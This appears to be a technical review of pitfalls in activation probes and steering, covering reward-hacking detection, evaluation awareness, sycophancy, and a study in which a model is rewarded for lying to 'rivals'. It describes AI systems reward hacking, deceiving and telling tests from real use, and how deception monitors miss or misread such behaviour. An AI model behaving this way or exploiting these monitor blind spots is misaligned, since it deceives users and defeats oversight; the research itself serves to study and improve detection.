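Here a is +1 if the answer cheats and −1 if it doesn't, and b is +1 if the answer contains the extra function and −1 if it doesn't. The vectors u and v are the traces that cheating and the extra function leave in the activations. In any answer, a and b agree with probability q, and the noise averages to zero.

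Among cheating answers, b is +1 with probability q and −1 with probability 1 − q, so its average is 2q − 1. The mean activation is therefore u + (2q − 1)v for cheating answers, and the same with the sign reversed for honest ones. The difference of the two means is

d = 2u + 2(2q − 1)v.

If cheating and the extra function always occur together, q is 1 and d is 2u + 2v. If u and v are also perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3, d has a cosine of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with the cue and only 0.32 with the concept. Ignoring noise, an answer's score is then proportional to a + 9b. An honest answer with the extra function scores 8 and a cheating answer without it scores −8, so d misclassifies every answer that has the cue or the concept but not both.

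If q is 0.5, the second term is zero and the cue drops out, however strong its trace is.

A few examples where the cue and the label disagree are not enough to make the direction follow the concept. If they agree in a fraction q of the fitting data, the score is proportional to a + 9(2q − 1)b, where a stands for the concept and b for the cue, so the cue outweighs the concept once q exceeds 5/9. At q = 0.9 the direction gets every disagreement wrong, but it has an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.99 on new answers from the same source because disagreements are rare there. A trained probe can do better, since fitting penalises its mistakes on the exceptions. But at q = 1 no fitting method can separate the label from the cue, because they coincide on all the fitting data.

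Steering doesn't solve the problem either, because adding a multiple of d adds both u and v, and a change in behaviour could come from u or v.

### Crossing the cue with the concept

The most direct remedy is to choose texts so that q is 0.5. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier researchers had mostly trained probes to detect it by contrasting benchmark questions with chat messages, which also differ in layout.

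Devbunova put together four groups of prompts. The first two, which are the usual ones, were questions from three standard benchmarks and users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The third was opening lines from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogue. For the fourth, another language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. Devbunova then trained one probe on the first two groups and another on all four, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

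| Prompts | Format | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The two-group probe sorted the prompts almost perfectly by format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified ShareGPT messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in academic prose without the benchmark layout. The rewriting model sometimes filled in answers, which nearly hid part of the effect. Until Devbunova removed those answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

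The second probe's 7.2% shows that crossing removed most of the dependence on format, but it doesn't show that the probe found a general concept of being tested. Every ordinary prompt still came from ShareGPT and no test did, so the probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT messages even after rewriting. There is some reason to suspect this, because AdvBench and HarmBench are safety benchmarks and the probe labelled none of their prompts as tests. Crossing removes only the cues the researcher thought of. A good check for other cues is to hold out whole sources, for instance by testing on ordinary prompts from a different collection.

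*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four groups to examine models' answers when asked whether a prompt is a test. On a set of chat transcripts, the best of 37 models had reached an AUROC of 0.714. On the crossed prompts, the best score was 0.622, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. The Gemma model scored above 0.9 on real benchmark questions but near zero on ordinary prompts in benchmark format. The transcripts and the crossed prompts differ in more than format, so format may not account for the whole drop.

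For the coding model, the researcher needs both cheating and honest answers, each with and without an extra function. The researcher can add a harmless helper function of similar length to honest solutions. Cheating answers without an extra function are harder to find, but they can come from the environment from Deng and colleagues in which models memorise the example cases. If the four groups differ in size, the researcher should subtract honest from cheating separately for answers with and without the function, then average the two differences. This has the same effect as setting q to 0.5.

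### Placebo directions

A researcher can't vary a cue independently of cheating if nobody has noticed the cue. Placebo directions, which represent something irrelevant to cheating, can reveal that such a cue exists, because they shouldn't separate cheating answers from honest ones.

In an informal experiment from July 2026, a researcher used a direction to keep the run_tests() hack out of a model. During training, answers that the direction marked as cheating updated a separate part of the model, which the researcher later deleted. The model hacked in 32.3% of test answers without this method and in none with a direction computed from cheating and clean solutions. A direction for vampires versus werewolves also reduced hacking to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

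This happened because the researcher, to make hacking appear sooner, had mixed about four ready-made cheating answers into each batch of 32 for the first 30 steps, but no ready-made honest ones. The injected answers therefore differed from the model's own in source as well as in honesty, and the difference in source was so large that it showed up even along an irrelevant direction.

The simple model shows how this can happen. If a placebo direction is perpendicular to u and has a cosine of 0.2 with the cue, the two groups' average scores differ by 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 when q is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the placebo's AUROC is about 0.95. A random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the cue, which gives an AUROC of about 0.57. Random directions are therefore a much weaker control than directions computed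 from real texts. Placebos can also point the wrong way by chance, so an AUROC of 0.05 should count as the same degree of separation as 0.95.

The researcher then repeated the comparison using only answers from the model being trained, this time scoring each direction from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses. On ordinary activations, the two cheating directions scored 0.37 and 0.33, compared with 0.26 for the placebo direction, vampires versus werewolves, and 0.69 for a direction fitted to the true labels. The best score for a cheating direction anywhere in the model was 0.45, and the placebo scored 0.20 there. The cheating directions carried some information about cheating, but far less than the first result had suggested.

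One placebo is not enough. Even with 19 similar placebos, a real direction that was no better than them would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. The choice of placebos also matters, and none of Wu and Tang's, for instance, concerned extra functions. The researcher should add a direction for the suspected cue, such as honest code with a helper function minus honest code without one. If this direction separates the hacks just as well as the cheating direction does, the cue is enough to explain the separation.

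Steering experiments also need a control for format. Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along an evaluation direction at three layers and changed its behaviour on three tasks. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the change. But the evaluation direction may have pushed the model towards benchmark format. Steering with a direction computed from the same ordinary prompts in two formats would test this.

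### Classifiers that read only the text

A probe's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a classifier that uses only the text. If a classifier based on word counts, length or a simple rule does just as well, the probe's success isn't evidence of anything beyond what is visible in the text.

The overlap can be complete, as in one small informal study of reward hacking. A researcher trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a reward check that accepted both the correct answer and the one obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included this wrong number, presented as an earlier answer, and within about five training steps the model was copying it.

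A probe on the model's activations detected the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998. A rule that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance, on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe therefore gave no early warning and added no information beyond what the output already showed. The study used one run of one small model, but the check takes very little effort to repeat elsewhere.

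Text classifiers also do well on behaviours that seem less mechanical. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied models that give in when a user pushes back on a correction or a neutral reply. They balanced the average length of the two classes and trimmed each answer to the part that showed whether the model had given in. They then compared activation probes with a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones.

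| Model | What the user insists on | Probe's AUROC | Word classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | False claim | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False claim | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

This is unsurprising because the models use stock phrases. Gemma may open with "You are absolutely right" when it gives in, and may say that it understands the user disagrees when it doesn't. Baez and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that the activations contain at least a little more information than the words do, particularly in Llama. But a word counter ignores word order, and a stronger text classifier might close even the gap of 0.08.

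The same word-classifier baseline would help test the main finding of Baez and colleagues. Llama's probes transferred poorly between the two kinds of sycophancy (AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.70), which they interpret as evidence of distinct representations. But a word classifier would also transfer poorly if the model uses different stock phrases when it accepts a false claim and when it adopts an opinion.

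Equal scores don't prove that a probe relies on the same words as a text classifier. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared word classifiers with probes trained on one Qwen model and transferred to a smaller one. They tested both on ordinary test sets, on sets that excluded any text containing one of the word classifier's 50 most useful words, and on sets where the two classes had similar vocabularies.

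| Property | Method | Ordinary test | Without the 50 words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Words | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Content needing moderation | Words | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Content needing moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreak attempts | Words | 0.982 | not possible | 0.828 |
| Jailbreak attempts | Probe | 0.934 | not possible | 0.778 |

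On content needing moderation, the probe did slightly worse than the word classifier in the ordinary test, but its performance dropped less when the vocabulary changed, so the two methods relied on partly different information. Removing the 50 words is biased against the word classifier, because Lee and Kondor chose them for their value to it. Matching vocabularies is a fairer test, and the toxicity probe also lost about 10 points there, so vocabulary had contributed to its ordinary score. For jailbreak attempts, every positive example contained at least one of the 50 words. Removing them left nothing to detect, so that dataset can't show whether a model represents jailbreaks apart from their vocabulary.

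A probe that uses activations from before the model starts to answer should be compared with a baseline that uses the prompt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured how far each probe beat the best of four such baselines, which used the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test splits.

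A probe for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer did better, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 2.2-point margin was again within the noise. Margins this small also overstate the probe's advantage, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for Qwen but the best of only four baselines.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the researcher collects texts that contain the cue but not the concept and checks whether the probe still fires.

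Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two deception probes from an earlier study on three kinds of text. In the first, a model made false statements as open sarcasm or because the user had asked for wrong answers only. In the second, it spoke as a medieval peasant or an alien who couldn't know better. In the third, it recited, translated or paraphrased a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. Gupta and colleagues labelled all of these texts honest because nobody was trying to mislead anyone, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive.

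This is good evidence that the probes don't isolate an intention to deceive, but weaker evidence about what they do detect, which could be false statements, talk about deception or the tone of a role-play. Whether a hit is labelled correct also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A researcher who claims only to detect false statements would count a hit on sarcasm as correct.

A deception probe can also produce many false alarms because an unusual style of text raises all its scores, pushing honest texts past a cut-off chosen on other data. Testing the probe on deceptive texts in the same style shows whether this is the cause. If it ranks deceptive role-plays above honest ones, it still carries information about deception, and only the cut-off needs to change.

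For the coding model, the derivation gives an exact prediction, which the researcher can test by computing the direction's AUROC only on honest answers with an extra function and cheating answers without one. The AUROC should be near 0 if the cue dominates the direction and near 1 if the concept does. A value near 0.5 would mean that the direction tracks neither, or that the two contributions cancel out.

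Researchers can also look for cues by examining what feeds into a probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a sentiment probe for film reviews back to features inside the model and found that the most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 cases and about equally active on positive and negative reviews. This feature apparently detects that a text is a film review, which suggests trying the probe on other kinds of text.

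Passing a stress test rules out only the cues in that test. For example, a deception probe that doesn't activate on sarcasm may still activate on legal threats.

### Random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples can usually fit any labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control-task accuracy.

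A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Accounting for selectivity can also reverse a ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, by 31.4 points to 26.0.

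Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations identify individual words very clearly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is trivial for a lookup table that stores each word's label, so the task doesn't resemble natural language.

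High selectivity doesn't rule out a surface cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property." But if every cheating answer contains an extra function, a probe that detects the function will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. In the arithmetic study, for instance, the probe's AUROC was only 0.54 with shuffled labels, so it hadn't memorised its examples, but everything it detected was visible in the output.

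Shuffling labels answer by answer is also a weaker check than the one Hewitt and Liang proposed, because the shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new answers. For the coding model, a closer equivalent is to give each LeetCode problem a random label that all its answers share, then split each problem's answers between the training and test sets. If a probe can predict these labels on the test set, it can identify problems, and its score for detecting cheating may come partly from identifying the problems on which the policy usually cheats. Putting all the answers to a problem on the same side of the split prevents this.

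### Running the same texts through both models

A direction's score can rise during reinforcement learning just because the policy writes more cheating answers. To separate this effect from that of the changed weights, the researcher saves answers from the model before and after training and runs every answer through both versions. The two versions share a vocabulary, so the researcher can feed both the same tokens without having either generate text. Suppose the average scores along a fixed direction are as follows (the numbers are invented).

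| Model that reads | Starting model's answers | Trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Trained model | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The usual comparison, from the top left cell to the bottom right, gives a rise of 1.6. Changing only the texts accounts for 1.3 of this, and changing only the weights on the starting model's answers accounts for 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the trained model reads its own answers. A paper that reported the full 1.6 as an internal change would mostly be describing a change in what the model writes.

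The arithmetic study made a comparison of this kind after ordinary training with a sound reward check. The researcher ran the same correct answers through the model before and after training. The weights had changed by only about 0.03%, but the activations had changed by up to about 25% in the last layer. Because the texts were identical, the change in activations must come from the weights. Random weight changes of the same size altered the deep layers' activations about 100 times less, so the effect of training isn't just what any small disturbance would produce.

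Using the same texts doesn't make a surface cue harmless. Training can change how strongly the model represents the cue. If u and v become u′ and v′, the gap between cheating and honest answers along a fixed direction w changes by

2w·(u′ − u) + 2(2q − 1)w·(v′ − v).

The cue cancels out here only if training did not change v or if q is 0.5. A policy rewarded thousands of times for writing run_tests() may well represent that function more strongly than before, whether or not it represents cheating. The researcher therefore has to run both models on texts that cover all four combinations: cheating with and without the function, and no cheating with and without it.

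Another possible confound is that each model reads some text it would rarely write. The starting model almost never overwrites the tests, so its activations on such answers may partly reflect surprise. To help check this, the researcher can run both models on cheating and honest answers from a third model, which are unfamiliar to both. Measuring the change along placebo directions also helps check whether training shifted the activations in general.

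Activations can also change without a change in what the model computes. Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, two models can give identical output scores on every input while their final-layer activations differ by an invertible linear transformation. Runs from a shared starting model are unlikely to drift far in this way, but showing that a change affects behaviour still requires an intervention.

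With few training runs, a probe can learn to distinguish individual models instead of the property being studied. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identified which of five secret words a model had learned in fine-tuning, even from activations on identical or unrelated texts. But the training and test data included activations from the same checkpoints, so the probes may have distinguished the checkpoints instead of the words. Testing on a checkpoint left out of the probe's training data would separate these explanations, but would require at least one more run for each word.

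### When the cue is part of the mechanism

A surface cue can be part of the mechanism being studied. In the LeetCode environment, the model cheats by defining run_tests(). A direction that tracks this definition may be what the model uses when it overwrites the tests, so a researcher who matched samples to remove every difference related to the function could discard the mechanism along with the confound. Similarly, a model that behaves more cautiously when a prompt looks like a benchmark is responding to format, so a probe for format could be the right way to predict its behaviour.

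A researcher can test this with crossed texts, which yield a direction for each factor. The difference between cheating and honest answers, averaged over answers with and without the function, estimates u. The difference between answers with and without the function, averaged over cheating and honest ones, estimates v. The researcher can then ablate each direction separately in the trained model and count how often the model still overwrites the tests. If only ablating v changes this count, the evidence supports a claim about a representation of the function, but not a broader claim about "cheating".

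Kazei's steering experiment shows that steering can change a model's behaviour by changing the opening words of its answers. Steering Qwen3-1.7B's activations along any of three refusal directions turned most of its wrong answers into ones that began like refusals, usually with "As". Only about a third of these became actual refusals. Making the model begin with the same words, without steering, produced refusals at the same rate. This suggests that the directions mainly control how an answer opens. Researchers who steer a model along a cheating direction can run the same comparison by starting the answer with the first line of a run_tests() function and letting the unsteered model continue.

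## A worked case: looking for the truth in a model rewarded for lying

In the coding model, a probe can't separate cheating from the extra function if the two always appear together. Similarly, a probe in a study of lying may be unable to separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game in which these two can be separated. The study also depends on a few training runs and one kind of task, so all three limits appear in it.

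Jayabahu cites two earlier studies in which deception probes scored worse than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.37. One tested models after reinforcement learning, and the other tested models told to deceive. Such a score does not necessarily mean that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

### A game with one secret bit

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by saying an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. If the flag is 1, it should answer K to an ally and L to a rival. The code changes randomly from trial to trial, so a probe can't read the bit just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

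The rewards were as follows.

| | Truthful answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| To an ally | +1 | −1 |
| To a rival | −2 | +1.5 |

If allies and rivals are equally common, a model that always tells the truth earns −0.5 on average, one that always lies earns +0.25, and one that plays as intended earns +1.25.

Jayabahu trained an adapter on Google's Gemma-2-9B with REINFORCE, an algorithm that, like GRPO, makes well-rewarded answers more probable. In all three seeds, the trained model lied to rivals every time and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. For comparison, other models without this training received a system prompt telling them to lie to rivals.

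The same recipe failed on three other models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the bit was. Qwen2.5-14B ended up lying to everyone, and the positive average reward for always lying may have contributed to this. Qwen learned the game with a revised reward table that gave +1 for the intended answer and −2 for the other, whoever was asking.

### Two labels that coincide

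The probes are linear and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. On every ally trial, the true bit is also the answer the task prescribes. Fitting a probe on these trials to predict the true bit therefore produces the same probe as fitting one to predict the prescribed answer, because the activations and labels are the same. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show whether it tracks the true bit or the prescribed answer.

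On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which fixes the relation between their AUROCs. Suppose the probe gives two rival trials with a true bit of 1 scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 scores of 0.3 and 0.8. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for the truth is 1/4. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative trials swap places, so each pair that was ranked correctly is now ranked wrongly and vice versa. The AUROC becomes 3/4. Ties count as half either way, so in general

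AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

Jayabahu checked this in 751 combinations of model setup and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The check confirms only that the code works, since the result follows from the labels. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is the same result as 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The simple model of activations used for the coding example shows when the ranking reverses. With t and p as +1 or −1 for the true bit and the prescribed answer, and u and v as their traces, it becomes

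x = t·u + p·v + noise.

On ally trials p = t, so the difference of the means is again d = 2(u + v). On rival trials p = −t, and the average score is

d·x = 2t(u + v)·(u − v) = 2t(|u|² − |v|²).

The direction ranks rival trials correctly if the truth leaves a longer trace than the prescribed answer, and in reverse if the answer's trace is longer. An AUROC near 0 can therefore occur even when the truth leaves a clear trace, because the answer may leave a longer one. Jayabahu used logistic regression instead of subtracting means, so the formula is only a guide to how those probes behave.

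Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already pointed out a similar ambiguity. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could track either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes usually tracked the correct answer, but later-layer probes were less predictable.

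### Adding rival trials to the fitting data

When a probe is fitted on both roles, with the true bit as the label, the truth and the prescribed answer disagree in about half the examples. On the three rewarded Gemma models, Jayabahu compared such a probe with one fitted only on allies, testing both on the same held-out rival trials. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 ± 0.005 (mean and standard deviation over the three training seeds), while the probe fitted on both roles reached 1.000 in every seed. With only three runs, the interval for the ally-fitted probe's average is wide, but its upper end is still only about 0.02, so a single seed does not account for the reversal.

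The probe fitted on both roles had 700 examples and the ally-fitted one about 350, so the comparison varied sample size as well as labels. Jayabahu did not fit a probe on 350 examples split between the roles, which would have removed this difference. More ally trials would probably not have fixed the ally-fitted probe, since the two labels would still coincide on those trials. Fitting a probe on both roles also requires rival trials labelled with the truth, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

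In four rewarded models, the cosine between the old and new probe directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. It would be −1 if the new probe were just the old one with its sign reversed. A sign-reversed probe would also fail on allies, but Jayabahu did not keep the new probe's AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so the study doesn't directly show that one probe works for both roles.

The results for other models show that the ally-fitted probe doesn't always reverse.

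| Model | Lies to rivals | Truthful to allies | Ally-fitted probe | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three seeds) | 100% | at least 99.8% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger steps and batches | 100% | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded, revised table | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 100% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
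| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same value to all rivals | 46.5% | 100% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same value to all rivals | 53.5% | 100% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models lie about half the time because they give a fixed answer that is wrong about half the time, not because they have partly learned to lie. Splitting the trials by the true bit shows this, since this Llama model always told rivals the truth when the bit was 1 and never did when it was 0.

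These cases help show what the ally-fitted probes track. A score that always matched the prescribed answer would have an AUROC of 0 for the truth in every row. A score that always matched the answer the model gave would have an AUROC equal to the average of the model's truthful rates for the two bits, which is about 0.5 in the last two rows. The measured values of 0.815 and 0.969 are closer to the 1 that a perfect probe for the truth would give. For the instructed Gemma model, matching the given answer would yield about 0.20, but the probe scored 0.015, closer to the 0 expected from matching the prescribed answer. These comparisons aren't decisive, because a probe's score is continuous and could reflect how strongly a model leans towards an answer. But the same fitting procedure clearly gave probes that behave differently in different models.

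The result also depends on the layer. In one seed of the rewarded Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly in some earlier layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 through the final layer, 42. The formula would produce this pattern if the trace of the prescribed answer grew as the model got closer to producing its answer. From the final layer alone, a researcher could have reported that the truth was missing, or from the middle layers alone, that training had no effect on the probe.

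Labels that coincide cause problems outside this game too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model questions such as 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared each probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". All but one of the existing probes they tested had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers in reverse on another test. In most of the probes' training data, the true answers were presumably also the ones that followed instructions.

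von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a probe on data that included questions where the system prompt demanded a false answer, and it scored 1.000 on the same test. That is unsurprising, since they chose the data to separate truth from compliance. Better evidence comes from texts in which models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 and the best existing one 0.901.

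*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance when the user had asked for dishonest statements, but a probe fitted on all kinds of data together did well on each kind.

### Refitting the probe for every prompt

A researcher can compare conditions by fitting a new probe in each one, or by fitting one probe and applying it unchanged everywhere, which is called freezing the probe. Jayabahu compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B without any reinforcement learning, using 15 system prompts that asked the model to lie to rivals in different ways. The weights were identical throughout, and the model answered with the digit itself instead of a coded letter.

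Probes refitted on ally trials for each prompt had final-layer AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on ally trials under one reference prompt and then frozen, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14 prompts, so the refitted probes' low scores don't show that some wordings hide the truth. For the prompt with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly under that prompt, so the usual check would not have revealed a problem with either.

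Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread. Under two of the prompts, it lied to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Among the 12 pairs of prompts with lying rates within five percentage points, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the ten pairs that could be compared.

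The prompts still changed the model's activations. From layer 16 onwards, changing the prompt moved the activations further on rival trials than on ally trials, for all 14 prompts. Refitting mixes such changes with changes in the probe itself, so we can't tell from the number alone which occurred. Jayabahu did not test whether another reference prompt would have given an equally stable frozen probe.

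A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu made a harder version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt says that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer than the second. A probe was fitted on both roles in the original game and then frozen. When applied to the rewarded Gemma model in the new game, it had an AUROC as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24. A researcher with only the frozen probe would have had reason to think that the truth was missing or reversed, when it was available along a different direction. The two probes were scored on different subsets of trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

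A frozen probe worked better in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), where the model also had to work out the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The training rewarded the model for saying that it did, even without a valid proof. In ten models that learned to bluff, a probe frozen before this training still distinguished between statements that followed and statements that did not, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

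However, the frozen probe's original cut-off failed, classifying 55% to 98% of the statements that don't follow as ones that do. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model no longer represented the difference. A probe that tracks the model's answers can produce a reversed ranking in the game with allies and rivals, but it would not have done so here, because the bluffing models gave the same verdict on most problems of both kinds.

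Researchers comparing prompts or checkpoints should therefore report both kinds of probe, as Jayabahu recommends. The frozen probe tests whether an old direction still works, and the refitted one tests whether any linear direction does. The refitted probe should be trained on data where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, or it may again track the prescribed answer instead of the truth.

### A difference between trained and instructed lying that did not replicate

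In the game without the letter code, Jayabahu found an apparent difference between learning to lie and being told to lie. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.000 at the final layer after reward training, compared with 0.985 to 0.998 when the same model was told to lie. This held over three seeds.

Jayabahu also intervened on the models, replacing each model's activations on rival trials with those from ally trials at a middle layer. This changed 99% to 100% of the rewarded model's answers, but only about 50% to 61% of the instructed model's. Together, the probe and intervention results seemed to show that reward training produces a distinct kind of internal deception.

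But the rewarded model also played the game perfectly, while the instructed one lied in only 73.5% of rival trials and answered correctly in 90.2% of ally trials. The internal difference could therefore come from how reliably each model lied rather than from whether it was rewarded for lying or instructed to lie.

Jayabahu tested this on the eight pairs in which both models played perfectly, which came from Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.000 for both models in every pair. Replacing the activations also changed nearly the same share of answers in the rewarded and instructed models. In Gemma, it changed 100% of the rewarded model's answers and 95.5% of the instructed model's. In Qwen2.5-14B, it changed 96% for both.

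The only clear difference was three tokens before the answer, where the ally-fitted probe's AUROC was higher in the rewarded model in all eight pairs, by 0.12 on average. This goes against the original idea that reward training hides the truth, which would have made the AUROC lower.

None of the matched pairs came from Llama, so the comparison changed the model family as well as the behaviour. Reward training and instruction might still have different effects in Llama. The ties at 0.000 also can't show that the paired models are the same internally, because 0 is the lowest possible AUROC. Jayabahu therefore calls the result a failure to reproduce the difference and doesn't claim that the two kinds of lying are equivalent.

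Checkpoints from the rewarded Llama runs allow a partial comparison within the same family. In all three seeds, the final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model lied to rivals at least 90% of the time, then fell almost to 0. Checkpoints that lied about as often as the instructed model therefore had nearly the same AUROC. This suggests that how reliably the model lies explains much of the contrast on Llama, although these checkpoints may have differed from the instructed model in how well they answered allies.

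Reliability doesn't fully explain the differences between models. The instructed Gemma model in the letter game lied less than 80% of the time, yet its ally-fitted probe scored 0.015. An instructed Mistral model lied to every rival, but its probe scored 0.970. It answered only 53% of allies truthfully, so it hadn't really learned to treat the roles differently. Matching models only on how often they lie to rivals would have grouped it with models that play a different strategy, so models need to be matched on their behavior toward both roles.

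### The better probe gave weaker control

The probe fitted on both roles reads the true bit more reliably, so its direction might also have more influence on the answer. Jayabahu tested this by steering models along each direction on rival trials.

In the instructed Gemma model, steering at layer 32 had a much larger effect along the ally-fitted direction than along the other direction. When the true bit was 1, the model told rivals the truth 42% of the time without steering. Across the tested strengths, that rate ranged from 16% to 93% with steering along the ally-fitted direction, but only from 37% to 52% along the other.

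The rewarded models were harder to steer toward truthful answers. In the rewarded Gemma model, steering along the direction fitted on both roles made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful, even with a push larger than the typical length of the activations. In the rewarded Qwen2.5-14B model, a push of about that length along the ally-fitted direction made every answer truthful when the bit was 1, but the same push along the other direction had no effect. When the push along the other direction was twice as strong, 57% of those answers were truthful.

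Neither direction made the models honest in general. In the instructed Gemma model, almost every answer remained false when the true bit was 0. Pushing a model to answer 1 makes its answer true when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0, so the larger effect may be only a bias towards answering 1. The game in which the model works out the bit supports this reading. In that game, pushing Qwen along the ally-fitted direction raised its truthful rate from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1, but lowered it from 19% to 11% when the bit was 0.

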